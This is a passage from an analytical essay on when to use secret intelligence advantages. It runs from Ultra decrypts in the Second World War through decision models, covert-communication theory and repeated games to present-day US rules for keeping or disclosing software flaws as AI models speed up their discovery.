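If Wavell gave such an order, he misjudged the risk and did harm by preventing a useful and fairly safe move. The British knew the target was Maleme and could have moved troops there without revealing that they were reading Enigma. German parachutists had attacked airfields in 1940, and anyone could see that Maleme was a likely target. The aircraft gathering in Greece would also have helped explain the move.

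If Beevor is right that Freyberg misunderstood a signal, secrecy may have done a different kind of harm by making the mistake harder to catch. Freyberg could discuss the source with hardly anyone on the island, and he had no trained specialist, like those at American headquarters in 1944, to correct him.

The Germans did not conclude from the fighting that the defenders had read their plan. The Luftwaffe kept using Enigma, which Bletchley Park continued to read.

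### The German police decrypts, 1941

In the summer of 1941, German police and SS units followed the army into the Soviet Union and shot large numbers of civilians, most of them Jews. They reported many of the shootings by radio in a hand cipher that Bletchley Park could read. On 7 August one senior SS commander reported that the executions in his area had passed 30,000. F. H. Hinsley's official history of British intelligence records 17 reports of Jews being shot between 23 and 31 August, in groups of 61 to 4,200.

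Churchill spoke about the killings in a broadcast on 24 August. He said that German "police-troops" were carrying out "scores of thousands" of executions, and called this "a crime without a name". He described the victims as Russian patriots and did not mention Jews.

On 13 September Kurt Daluege, the head of the German Order Police, warned his commanders that the enemy might be deciphering their radio messages. He told them to send execution figures by courier instead. The police also changed their cipher that autumn, but the British kept reading much of their traffic.

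These events are well documented, but the links between them are less certain. Churchill named the police and described killing on a scale similar to that in the decrypts, so he probably based his broadcast on them. He may have avoided mentioning Jews to protect the source, or for political reasons. Daluege's order came less than three weeks after the broadcast, so many readers have assumed that the broadcast prompted it. This is plausible, but the order did not mention Churchill, and the Germans had other reasons to worry about a simple hand cipher used close to the front.

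Churchill also received reports on the killings less often for a reason unrelated to Daluege's order. On 12 September, the day before the order, Bletchley Park's analysts wrote that their readers should by now have "sufficiently appreciated" that the police were killing all the Jews they caught. They proposed to stop reporting the shootings specially unless asked.

The British knew about the crimes but had little power to stop them. Most of the decrypts described people who were already dead, and no British force could reach the places named. The government could have published more. A general statement would have had fairly good cover, since the facts might have come from refugees or Soviet officials, but exact figures from named units would have been much more likely to reveal the codebreaking. A clearer warning might have persuaded some Jews further east to flee, though nobody can say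 how many would have heard it or been able to leave.

Because these decrypts stayed secret after the war, the prosecutors at Nuremberg did not have them, and historians could not study most of them until the 1990s.

### Why the survival of a source proves little

The Americans could still read JN-25 after killing Yamamoto, and the Allies could still read Enigma after attacking the tankers, but those outcomes don't show that either risk was wise. In 1988 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey studied the tendency to judge decisions by their results, which they called outcome bias. They asked people to judge decisions such as a surgeon's choice to operate. People rated the same decision more highly when the patient lived, although the surgeon had known the same facts in both versions.

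An example with invented numbers shows the mistake. Suppose an attack brings a gain worth 1 and has a 20% chance of exposing a source whose future value is 10. The average loss is 0.2 × 10 = 2, twice the gain, so the attack is not worth the risk. But the source will survive four times out of five, so a commander who attacks anyway will probably look wise.

Several successes are better evidence than one, but still not very strong. If a commander makes five such attacks and the risks are independent, the chance that the source survives them all is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. But the risks were not independent, because they all depended on the German navy's faith in Enigma. If the navy had asked Lieutenant Frowein to study the machine a year earlier, it might have treated the attacks on the tankers as proof that Enigma had been broken.

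Losing a source does not prove that using it was foolish. Churchill may have been right to tell the world about the killings, even if his broadcast did lead to Daluege's order.

It is fairer to judge these decisions by what the decision-makers knew at the time. Pound had good reason to protect Enigma in April 1943, when the convoys depended on it, and the Americans had a better case for attacking the tankers in June. Nimitz's decision is harder to defend. Reading JN-25 was helping him fight a war that was likely to last for years, and he risked that advantage to kill one man, with a cover story that his own pilots did not believe.

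## When to use a secret, and how much

Admiral Nimitz had to weigh one target against all the later messages that the Americans might lose by attacking it. The Allied officers who tracked the U-boat tankers could also choose how many refuelling meetings to attack. Political scientists, communications engineers, game theorists and economists have built mathematical models of such choices. A commander still has to estimate the numbers himself, but the models help him see which ones matter and whether each is a reason to act or to wait.

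### Waiting for high stakes

In *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, the political scientist Axelrod (1979) saw the same problem in cracked codes, spies, double agents and new weapons. Each can surprise an opponent, but using it usually risks revealing how the surprise was possible. He asked when to take that risk and when to save the resource for a later event that might matter more. In a footnote, he cites Cave Brown for the story that Coventry was sacrificed, and two historians who dispute it.

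Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, revised the model, mainly for attacks that exploit unknown software flaws. They divide time into periods, such as years, and use these quantities:

- The stakes, s, are what the holder would gain by using the resource in the current period. He knows today's stakes and how often each level occurs, but not when high stakes will come.
- Stealth, S, is the probability that the resource survives a period in which he uses it.
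- Persistence, P, is the probability that it survives a period in which he does not.
- The discount factor, w, is the present worth of a gain of 1 in the next period. If w is 0.9, a dollar next year counts as 90 cents today.
- The threshold, T, is the lowest stakes at which he chooses to use the resource.

The holder controls only the threshold, T. A low threshold lets him use the resource often, but for smaller gains, and he may have lost it by the time something important happens.

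Let G(T) be his average gain on the occasions when he acts, and V the value of holding the resource. If today's stakes reach the threshold, he gets the gain and keeps the resource with probability S. If they do not, he gets nothing today and keeps it with probability P. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × [G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)] × wPV

V appears on both sides because a resource that survives is worth as much next period as it is now, apart from the discount. Collecting the terms in V gives

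V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)]

The best threshold is the one with the highest V.

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with a fair die that sets each year's stakes at 1 to 6. Suppose that w and P are both 0.9 and that using the resource halves its chance of survival, so S is 0.45. A holder who acts on a roll of 3 or more uses the resource in two years out of three, on average, and gains an average of 4.5 each time. The value of the resource is then (2/3 × 4.5) / (0.19 + 2/3 × 0.405) = 3 / 0.46, or about 6.5. The table compares this policy with the others, and also covers a resource that never survives use and a die with much more unequal stakes.

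| Lowest roll on which he acts | Share of years in which he acts | V with S = 0.45 | V with S = 0 | V with S = 0.45 and stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 5.9 | 3.5 | 17.6 |
| 2 | 83% | 6.3 | 3.9 | 19.6 |
| 3 | 67% | **6.5** | 4.1 | 21.7 |
| 4 | 50% | 6.4 | **4.2** | 23.8 |
| 5 | 33% | 5.6 | 4.0 | **24.6** |
| 6 | 17% | 3.9 | 3.1 | 20.7 |

The best threshold is 3 in the basic game and 4 if the resource never survives use. With the unequal stakes it is 16, the fifth face of the die.

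A simpler rule for a single decision follows from the same terms. Acting today is worth s + wSV, and waiting is worth wPV, so the holder should act when

s ≥ w(P − S)V

The right-hand side is the future value he can expect to lose by acting. It is about 2.6 in the basic game, so he should act on a 3. With no stealth it is about 3.4, so he should act on a 4, and with the unequal stakes it is about 10, so he should act on a 16.

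Low stealth favours waiting because it makes each use more likely to be the last. With P fixed at 0.8, the best threshold in Axelrod and Iliev's calculations falls from 3 to 1 as S rises from 0.1 to 0.7. When S equals P, using the advantage is no more likely to end it than waiting is, so the holder should act every time.

High persistence favours waiting because the resource will probably still be there when the stakes rise. If it has only a 10% chance of surviving the year unused, the holder should use it immediately, however low the stakes. If it is certain to survive unused and has an even chance of surviving use, the holder should wait until the stakes reach 4.

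Rare events with very high stakes also favour waiting, because a holder who loses the resource today may not have it when one occurs. But if he waits too long, he may lose the resource before he ever uses it. The chance is one in six if he acts only on stakes of 16 or 32, and one in three if he acts only on stakes of 32.

If the stakes never change, the holder of a secret gains nothing by waiting. Axelrod and Iliev give the example of criminals with stolen credit card details, whose next theft will be worth about as much as this one. They should use the details as soon as they can and for as long as they work.

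The wartime rules fit this model fairly well. The ban on risking Ultra for a momentary tactical advantage set a high threshold, and the reconnaissance rule raised S, so commanders could act when less was at stake. The value of a source, V, also changes with events. When Dönitz withdrew his U-boats from the convoy routes, V fell for a time, and so did the stakes needed to justify attacking the tankers.

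Waiting to use a secret can be less attractive in peacetime. If a source faces the same risk of loss each year, it is more likely to be lost before the next important event when such events are years apart. Axelrod notes that a government expecting a long peace therefore has some reason to use its secrets for smaller gains, such as influencing a rival's defence spending.

### A disputed case: rare earths in 2010

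Axelrod and Iliev also use the model to criticise China's decision to stop exporting rare earths, which manufacturers need for electronics and cars. On 7 September 2010 a Chinese trawler collided with a Japanese patrol ship near disputed islands, and Japan detained the captain. China, which controlled 97% of the world's rare earth exports, halted them on 21 September, and Japan released the captain within three days. Japan, the United States and other countries then invested in production outside China.

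China's hold on the market was well known, but its ability to surprise other countries by using that hold resembled a secret advantage. In Axelrod and Iliev's view, this ability had high persistence, because other countries had willingly closed their own mines and bought the cheaper Chinese supply. It had very low stealth, because once China had used it, everyone could see the danger and prepare. They conclude that China should have saved it for something more important than a dispute over a trawler captain.

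Their reasoning follows from their estimates, but in hindsight their estimate of stealth looks too low. They believed that China could no longer coerce others this way. In 2025, however, China restricted rare-earth exports during a trade dispute with the United States, and foreign carmakers soon ran short. New mines and refineries take many years to build, so an opponent may fully understand a threat and still be unable to remove it quickly.

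### What the threshold model leaves out

The model's most serious omission is that an opponent can learn gradually. The model has a single value of S, so in it the tenth use is no more dangerous than the first. But a suspicious opponent considers each incident together with the earlier ones. In the example of the intercepted supply ships, the naval staff's suspicion passed one half only at the fourth interception without cover. If the staff changed its cipher only then, the first three uses would be safe and the fourth would end the source, which no single value of S can describe.

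Axelrod proved that a threshold rule is the best policy for his kind of model, but found that it may not be best in a broader class of models, where conditions can change from one period to the next. For example, if an opponent can grow suspicious, the holder might do best to use the secret freely while suspicion is low and then stop for a while, even if the stakes have risen.

Stealth also varies from one use to another. The interception of Yamamoto was both valuable and unusually hard to explain as luck. If the most valuable opportunities tend to be the most revealing, a holder who estimates S from routine uses will be too willing to use the secret on those opportunities.

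In the model, the stakes do not depend on what the holder does, although in reality an attack can easily start a larger conflict. Axelrod also maximises the average gain, so he ignores any special fear of a disastrous loss. He warns that leaders may be too confident that they can predict their opponents just when the stakes become large. Axelrod and Iliev do not analyse what happens when both sides hold secret resources and learn from each other. They leave that case to later research.

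Finally, a resource in the model either works or does not. That assumption fits a broken cipher better than a file that an opponent might copy and use.

### How many extra successes chance can hide

A holder who uses his secret many times also has to think about the pattern. Suppose that one in ten of a navy's patrols normally finds an enemy ship, and that the enemy knows this. In 400 patrols he expects about 40 finds, but the number will vary by chance. The usual measure of this variation is the standard deviation, and about two-thirds of results fall within one standard deviation of the average. For independent trials it is

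√(number of trials × chance of success × chance of failure)

For 400 patrols, each with a 10% chance of a find, the standard deviation is √(400 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 6. If the navy uses decrypts to make six extra finds, a total of 46 instead of the expected 40 will look unremarkable.

For 1,600 patrols, the average is 160 finds and the standard deviation is 12. The navy has sent four times as many patrols but can hide only twice as many extra finds, so the extra finds must fall from 1.5% of patrols to 0.75%.

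The longer the navy keeps the same advantage, the easier it is to detect. If the advantage adds 1.5 percentage points to the chance of a find on each patrol, the navy makes on average 24 extra finds in 1,600 patrols, which is two standard deviations. In 6,400 patrols it makes 96, which is four. Chance alone would produce a total that high in only about one in 30,000 such series. The enemy might see nothing odd in any single patrol and still conclude from the total that something was wrong.

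Some patterns need no statistics, as when Allied forces turned up at every one of the German navy's recent meeting points in 1943.

### The square-root law of covert communication

*Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) proves a similar limit for hidden radio messages. A sender, Alice, wants to reach a receiver, Bob, without a watcher, Willie, noticing that she is transmitting. Encryption would hide what she says but not the transmission itself. All the channels carry random noise, and Alice tries to keep her signal faint enough for Willie to mistake it for noise.

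Willie can raise a false alarm when Alice is silent or miss her when she transmits. If he guesses without listening, the probabilities of these two errors add up to 1. Alice aims to keep their sum at 1 − ε or more, where ε is a small number she chooses, so that listening helps him very little.

Bash and colleagues prove that over n symbols Alice can send Bob a number of bits proportional to √n without Willie reliably detecting her. She and Bob must share a codebook that Willie does not have, and she must know a minimum level for the noise at Willie's receiver. If the number of bits grows faster than √n, then as n increases, either Willie becomes almost certain to detect her or Bob cannot read the message reliably.

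The reason is similar to the one for the patrols. Willie can measure the average power of everything he receives. If the noise has average power N, the standard deviation of his measurement over n symbols is N × √(2/n), so listening for longer makes it more precise. Alice has to keep the power she adds within that shrinking margin, so she must reduce it in proportion to 1/√n. For a faint signal, the information in each symbol is roughly proportional to its power, so the total information in n symbols grows roughly in proportion to n × 1/√n = √n.

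Suppose she can hide 1,000 bits in a million symbols. She can then hide 10,000 bits in a hundred million. The total keeps growing as she sends more symbols, but the average per symbol falls towards zero.

Willie could use better tests than a power measurement, but Bash and colleagues show that Alice can defeat those too. They use relative entropy, which measures how easily an observer can tell two probability distributions apart. When Alice's power is small, the relative entropy from each symbol is proportional to the square of her power. Halving her power cuts the evidence in each symbol to a quarter, so Willie needs four times as many symbols to collect the same amount. Related mathematics gives a square-root law for steganography, the hiding of messages in pictures or other files. The hider can safely change a number of symbols proportional to the square root of the file's length.

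The theorem is about sending bits, which a codebreaker does not do, so it does not apply directly to convoys or bombing raids. But in the patrol example, the evidence left by a small advantage also grows with the square of the advantage and with the number of trials.

### How noise relaxes the limit

The limit depends heavily on what the watcher knows about normal conditions. *Covert Communication with Finite Blocklength in AWGN Channels* (2017) cites proofs that a sender can transmit undetected at a constant rate if the watcher is unsure of the noise level at his own receiver. He then can't tell a faint signal from slightly louder noise, however long he listens.

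In the naval example, the enemy might think the normal success rate is somewhere between 10% and 12%. The navy could then raise its rate to 12% and keep it there indefinitely. The Germans were in a similar position in 1943. They did not know how good Allied radar was, so their uncertainty could hide a steady advantage, not just a few lucky finds.

*Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (Wang, Wornell and Zheng, 2015) describes another exception to the square-root limit. For channels with a limited set of signals, the limit holds unless Alice can imitate silence exactly by mixing other signals in the right proportions. Similarly, a commander might already send patrols north or south at random, half the time each way. He could then use decrypts to choose each day's direction while keeping the overall proportions equal. His route records would show nothing unusual,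 although his successes might still look suspicious.

*Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues, 2026) gives Willie much more information. He knows the public protocol and the timing, has the best available measurements of the channel, and subtracts his best estimate of all the public signals before he looks for Alice. The noise of his receiver and the errors in his subtraction remain. The number of bits Alice can hide is proportional to the combined variance of this remaining noise, multiplied by √n. Willie's better information therefore reduces the number of bits she can hide, but that number still grows as √n, provided that some noise remains and Willie knows how strong it is.

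If that noise varies over time in a known way, Alice should transmit with more power when it is stronger. Her power should rise roughly with the square of the noise variance, so when the variance doubles, she should use four times the power. By the same reasoning, it is better to use a secret more when there is more noise to hide it than to spread its use evenly over time. This supports the wartime practice of adding a target revealed by Ultra to a day's long list of ordinary raids.

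### Games against an opponent who watches

The engineers assume that Willie only watches. An enemy in war also changes his behavior as he learns, and the holder of a secret has to anticipate this. Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns studied the problem between 1965 and 1968 during research on arms control negotiations. Aumann's *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* later collected their reports to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

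In the basic model, chance selects one of several games. The informed player learns which one it is, while his opponent knows only the probabilities. They then play that game repeatedly, and each sees what the other did after every round. Whatever one gains, the other loses. The informed player cannot use his information without revealing some of it. Renault (2008) calls this the dilemma of the informed player in his survey, *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*.

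The right policy depends on what the opponent can do with what he learns. In *Using or Hiding Private Information*, Jacquemet and Koessler (2011) tested this in a laboratory with three small games. The games had only abstract payoffs, but they are easier to follow with a raider and a guard. One of two harbours, north or south, holds cargo that is useful to the raider. Each is equally likely to hold it, and only the raider knows which one does. Every round, he chooses a harbour to raid while the guard chooses one to defend. The guard sees where the raid took place but does not learn what the raider gained until the end.

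**A game in which the raider should ignore his information.** The raider gains 10 if he raids the useful harbour while the guard is at the other one, and nothing otherwise. In a single round he should raid the useful harbour. The guard has to guess which one that is, so the raider gains 5 on average. If they play again, the guard has seen where the raider went and defends that harbour from then on, so the raider gains nothing more. His average over n rounds is 5/n, which falls towards zero as n grows.

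Now suppose the raider chooses a harbour at random each time, as if he knew nothing. He picks the useful one half the time, and the guard is elsewhere in half of those cases, so he gains 2.5 a round on average for as long as the game lasts. No policy does better in the long run.

If the raider knows which round will be the last, he can do a little better by hiding his information until that round, when the guard has no time to respond. Over two rounds this gives an average of 3.75, the best possible. For the same reason, a source that is about to become useless is worth using.

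**In this game, the raider should reveal everything.** The guard can now reduce the loss but not prevent it. A raid on the useful harbour gains 6 if it is undefended and 4 if it is defended, and a raid on the other harbour gains nothing. Raiding the useful harbour reveals the secret at once, but the raider still gains 4 in every later round. If he hid his information by choosing a harbour at random, he would average only 2.5 a round.

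**A game in which he should reveal part of it.** The guard can now put his whole force at one harbour or divide it between them. The raider's gains are:

| The guard's choice | If the north is useful | If the south is useful |
|---|---|---|
| Whole force in the south | 9 | 3 |
| Whole force in the north | 3 | 9 |
| Force divided | 6 for raiding north, 0 for raiding south | 0 for raiding north, 6 for raiding south |

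If the raider reveals which harbour is useful, the guard puts his whole force there and holds him to 3 a round. If the raider chooses at random, the guard divides his force, and the raider again averages 3, because he picks the useful harbour only half the time.

The raider can do better by drawing lots once, before the first round. He chooses the useful harbour with probability 3/4 and the other with probability 1/4, then raids the chosen harbour in every round. If the guard sees him go north, the guard can conclude only that the north is useful with probability 3/4, even if he knows how the raider drew lots. The guard then loses 4.5 on average whether he puts his whole force in the north (3/4 × 3 + 1/4 × 9) or divides it (3/4 × 6), and 7.5 if he puts it all in the south. The raider's average rises from 3 to 4.5 because the guard is fairly confident but not certain.

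To hide a secret advantage, an attacker must sometimes raid the wrong harbour, and keep raiding it. In 1945 the US Ninth Air Force similarly bombed other targets near the two shell factories it wanted to destroy.

### The general result

Aumann and Maschler found one rule that covers all three games. Let p be the probability the opponent assigns to the north being useful, and let u(p) be what the informed player can gain per round at that belief if he ignores his information. In the last game, u is 3 when p is 1/2 but 4.5 when p is 1/4 or 3/4, so the informed player would prefer an opponent with either of those more extreme beliefs.

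The informed player can produce these beliefs by drawing lots, but not in any proportion he likes. If his opponent knows his strategy and applies Bayes' rule, the opponent's updated beliefs will average out to his starting belief. An opponent who starts at 1/2 can be moved to 3/4 half the time and to 1/4 the other half, but not to 3/4 every time.

The raider gets the best long-run average by choosing the most favourable split. That average is the height, at the starting belief, of a string stretched tightly over the top of the graph of u. The string traces the concavification of u, or "cav u". In the game where the raider should ignore his information, the curve is already a dome, so splitting cannot help. In the game where he should reveal everything, the curve is highest at the two certain beliefs, and the string runs straight between them.

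The informed player can beat this average for a while, but Renault shows that his extra gain per round over n rounds shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. His total extra gain therefore grows no faster than √n, though for a different reason from Alice's. To gain more than the average, he must act on what he knows, which changes the opponent's belief. If that belief starts at 1/2, the squares of all its later changes add up to at most 1/4 on average, which limits his total extra gain. *On repeated zero-sum games with incomplete information and asymptotically bounded values* (2015) gives the same reason for the slow growth of the total in games where a player without information would only break even.

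This applies only partly to codebreaking because it assumes that the opponent sees every action clearly and knows the informed player's strategy. The German navy could see that an aircraft had found a U-boat, but not whether a decrypt had led the aircraft there. Ultra could therefore keep producing gains in situations where the raider's information would have become worthless after one round.

The hidden fact in the basic model also never changes, whereas a cipher supplies new facts every day. *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2019) explains that with a fixed fact, the informed player can do all his revealing in the first round. If the fact keeps changing, he may have to reveal some information each time the opponent's belief drifts into a range that is bad for him. A new fact can restore his advantage, but only if the opponent has not discovered how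 he gets his facts.

The result also depends on how the players add up their gains. Bar Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) extend it from long-run averages to a wider class of long-run payoffs. They find that the informed player can still secure cav u, but the game may no longer have a single value that both sides can guarantee.

### What people do with such information

Jacquemet and Koessler ran their experiment at the University of Strasbourg in 2007. Each pair of participants played one of the three games repeatedly, in matches of one to five rounds, and kept the same roles throughout. When informed players should have revealed everything, they chose the obviously profitable action between 94% and 100% of the time. In the game that called for partial disclosure, they were usually close to the ideal of 75% in the middle rounds of longer matches.

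They were much worse at ignoring what they knew. In the first round of a two-round match they should have chosen at random, but they chose the obvious gain 89% of the time. They averaged 3.14 a round, well below the possible 3.75. They were more careful when they had more to lose, and in five-round matches the share of obvious choices rose from 58% in the first round to 98% in the last.

Having the information did not make players worse off overall. In five-round matches, informed players averaged 2.65, while uninformed players in the same position averaged 2.10. One reason is that the informed players' opponents did not exploit every clue.

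The stakes were only a few euros, so the experiment is only weak evidence about commanders. But the Ultra specialists saw the same weakness in the field, and described the temptation to act on Ultra without cover as almost irresistible. That temptation is a good reason to have written rules, even for intelligent people who understand the danger.

### The insider in a noisy market

An insider in a financial market may not need to hide completely. *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) describes a market where one trader knows what an asset is really worth and others, called noise traders, buy and sell for unrelated reasons. Market makers see only the total of all the orders and set the price at their best estimate of the asset's value. They know that an insider may be present, so they raise the price when the total leans heavily toward buying.

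The insider must therefore decide how much to buy. A larger order earns more at a given price but also pushes the price up. University notes on the model, *Strategic trade models of asymmetric information*, give the best order in a single auction as

order = (true value − expected value) × σ_noise / σ_value

Here σ_noise is the standard deviation of the noise traders' total order, and σ_value is the standard deviation of the asset's value as the market makers see it.

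Suppose σ_noise is 10,000 shares, σ_value is $2, and the insider knows the asset is worth $3 more than the market expects. He should buy 3 × 10,000 / 2 = 15,000 shares. On average, his order raises the price by $1.50, half the difference, and he makes $22,500. If the noise doubles, he should buy 30,000 shares. The price still rises by $1.50 on average, because the market makers raise it half as much for each share ordered, and his profit doubles to $45,000.

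The insider's order thus grows in proportion to the noise that hides it. But if the noise comes from independent traders of similar size, their orders partly cancel out, so four times as many traders produce only twice as much noise, and the insider can buy only twice as much. The number of extra finds grows with the number of patrols in the same way.

In Kyle's main model, the insider spreads his orders over a series of auctions, and the price moves gradually towards the true value. He loses his advantage in small steps and earns something at each one. A codebreaker can also ration his actions, but he may lose the whole source in a day if his enemy responds with a new cipher.

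## Present-day rules for software flaws and police intercepts

Intelligence services now often get messages by using software flaws to break into the phone or computer that stores them. The United States has published rules for deciding when to keep such a flaw secret. Police who read criminals' phones face a similar choice, but they must also answer to courts.

### Keeping a flaw or reporting it

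Most large programs contain mistakes, some of which let an outsider read data or take control of the machine. Security researchers call such a flaw a zero-day while the program's maker does not know about it and so has no fix, or patch, for it. An intelligence service that finds one can use it against anyone who runs the program. But the target's engineers may notice the intrusion, recover the attack code and tell the maker, whose patch then closes the flaw on every machine that installs it.

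Britain did not rely on Enigma, so it lost nothing by keeping the machine's weaknesses secret, but a government that keeps quiet about a flaw in Windows leaves its own hospitals and companies exposed to anyone else who finds it. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the NSA had used one such flaw for more than five years, through a tool named EternalBlue. After learning that somebody had stolen the tool, the agency warned Microsoft, which issued a patch that March. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April, and in May the WannaCry attack used it to lock computers around the world, including many in British hospitals.

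The US weighs these interests through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). The White House published the current charter in November 2017. The review board has members from the Departments of Defense, State, Justice, Treasury, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, and from the CIA, the Office of Management and Budget and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The NSA takes part through the Defense Department and runs the secretariat.

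An agency must submit any flaw it finds that is new and not publicly known. The other members have five working days to agree or object to the agency's recommendation. If they cannot reach a consensus, the board votes, and a member that disagrees can appeal to the National Security Council.

The charter groups the criteria under four headings:

- Defence: how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a patch.
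- Intelligence, police and military use: how valuable the flaw is, and whether the government could get the same result in another way.
- Commerce: how companies would react if they learned that the government had known.
- Foreign relations: how other countries would react.

The default is to report the flaw, "absent a demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it. Each year, the board must reconsider any flaw it has kept secret. It can also choose a middle course, such as telling allies in secret, limiting the government's own use, or informing the maker indirectly, which hides the source much as wartime cover did.

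The exceptions are broad. Agreements with foreign governments or private companies can restrict what the board may decide, as can sensitive operations. In 2016 the FBI paid a contractor to open an iPhone used by a gunman in San Bernardino, California. The bureau said it had bought only the use of the tool and did not know enough about the flaw to submit it for review.

Few figures are public. In 2015 the NSA said that it had historically disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its own review, but it did not say whether it had used them first. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* gives 39 disclosures for fiscal year 2023. Ten of these were flaws that the government had kept in earlier years and then reconsidered, so repeat reviews sometimes change the outcome. The intelligence agencies do not collect data on how many of the disclosed flaws software makers later patched,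 although the law requires them to report it, as Zetter points out in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. The number of flaws that agencies submit and the number they exclude from review go only to Congress in a classified report, so outsiders cannot tell whether 39 was most of the flaws or a small fraction.

### How long a flaw stays secret

The case for keeping a flaw secret depends on how likely it is to persist unused. The research organisation RAND measured this in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), using more than 200 flaws from 2002 to 2016. Federal Times reports that the public still did not know about 40% of them, and that the median time to build a working attack was 22 days. Flaws lasted 6.9 years on average, but a quarter were gone within about a year and a half and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years,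 according to SiliconANGLE's *Rand finds that unknown ‘zero-day’ flaws hang around a long time* (2017).

If the risk of loss were the same every year, an average life of 6.9 years would mean a yearly persistence of e^(−1/6.9), or about 0.87, which is close to the 0.9 in Axelrod and Iliev's basic game.

RAND estimated that outsiders rediscovered only about 6% of flaws within a year. A Harvard team soon put the figure at 15% to 20%, as The Hill reported in *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. In *What You See Is What You Get*, Herr and Schneier (2017) acknowledged two mistakes. The revised version of the study, *Taking Stock* by Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), then lowered the overall rate to 12.7%, with rates ranging from 10.8% for the Chrome browser to 21.9% for Android phones.

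RAND studied flaws that a private group had kept, while the Harvard team counted repeat reports of flaws in popular products, where many people search the same code. Repeat reports also tend to stop once a maker issues a patch, so counting them misses some rediscoveries that would otherwise have come later. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) allows for this by estimating each day's chance of rediscovery only among flaws still unpatched that day. None of these figures directly measures how often a foreign intelligence service finds the same flaw, since such a service would not report it.

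### AI-assisted discovery

These measurements date from a time when finding flaws took skilled people weeks. AI models found only single- or double-digit numbers of new flaws through most of 2025, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, found more than 500. In April Anthropic gave selected organisations a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) notes that by 13 November more than 100,000 flaws from all sources had been publicly disclosed that year, more than double the total for 2025.

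More discoveries lead to more rediscoveries only if different searchers find the same flaws. In the spring of 2026, open-source developers reported a lot of overlap. In an email discussion titled *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Greg KH (2026), a maintainer of the Linux kernel, wrote that different groups were reporting the same flaw within the few days it took to fix it. Bagnall (2026), who works on the file-sharing software Samba, estimated that "maybe a third" of valid security flaws were reported more than once. One contributor concluded that developers should treat any flaw found by a language model as already public.

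Experiments support the same conclusion, though less strongly. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) pools the results of many models searching the same code. Of 265 confirmed security flaws, only 38 were found by just one model. But the best model found only 60% of the total in two runs, so a single search misses many flaws.

*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether cheap models could find 95 flaws that the researchers' own company's AI system had already found. The best model found 65 in four attempts. The researchers had told the models which files to examine, which made the task much easier than searching a whole program. Even so, when the models also had a short security briefing on the code, there were 11 flaws that none of the ten models found, nine of them in C programs. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), three public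 models tried to find six flaws linked to Mythos. One model found three, another found one, and the third found none.

The bugs that AI models find may also overlap more with each other than with the bugs that people find. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) compared AI findings with 2,457 ordinary bugs that programmers had fixed in 20 projects. Within the same type of bug, findings from repeated runs of one model overlapped with each other about six times as much as with the human fixes. Most of the bugs that only the models found were real. If security flaws follow the same pattern, an agency should expect a rival's AI to find the flaws that the agency's own AI found, while some flaws found by people may stay secret longer.

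### What shorter lives mean for hoarding

The Cipher Brief's *Anthropic Mythos We've Opened Pandora's Box* predicts that companies will find and patch flaws that governments have held for years, and that intelligence sources will "go dark". The early evidence is mixed. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares large American firms that had Mythos with Chinese technology firms that did not. The American firms more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese firms, and the probability that attackers were already exploiting a flaw when its maker disclosed it fell by about 70%. But the number of flaws that attackers exploited did not change. The probability seems to have fallen mainly because defenders were finding many flaws that attackers did not have. If defenders had been patching the flaws that attackers already had, the number of exploited flaws would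 probably have fallen too, at least after a while.

If others rediscovered a third of the remaining secret flaws every three months, only (2/3)⁴, or about 20%, would survive a year. In Axelrod and Iliev's basic dice game, each use halves the resource's chance of survival. With a persistence of 0.87, the holder should wait for a roll of 3, and the resource is worth 6.3. With a persistence of 0.2, the holder should use it at once whatever the stakes, and its value drops to 3.8.

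When others rediscover software flaws faster, a government that also has to protect its own citizens has a stronger reason to report the flaws it finds. Each flaw is worth less as a weapon, and a rival is more likely to find it and use it against those citizens. But an agency that thinks only of its own operations might instead attack sooner and more often, since it gains little by waiting.

AI may also make new flaws cheaper to find, so an agency could replace the flaws it loses instead of protecting a stockpile. Before this wave of discoveries, RAND estimated that keeping at least five working cyber weapons would cost about $125 million to $375 million over five years. The range was wide because nobody knew how long the flaws would last. Cheaper discovery would lower that cost, but it is not yet clear whether this would outweigh the added cost of replacing flaws more often if they last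 less time.

Repairs also take time, and attackers can keep using a known flaw against anyone who has not installed the patch. Pesoli (2026) argues in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* that the capacity to review and release repairs is becoming the scarce resource. Google's Project Zero, which searches for flaws in other companies' products, will shorten its disclosure window to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028, as Arghire (2026) reports in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*. The US government has announced a programme, Gold Eagle, to coordinate the handling of flaws. Geller (2026) reports in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts considered the programme's promises overblown but said it could help organisations decide what to patch first.

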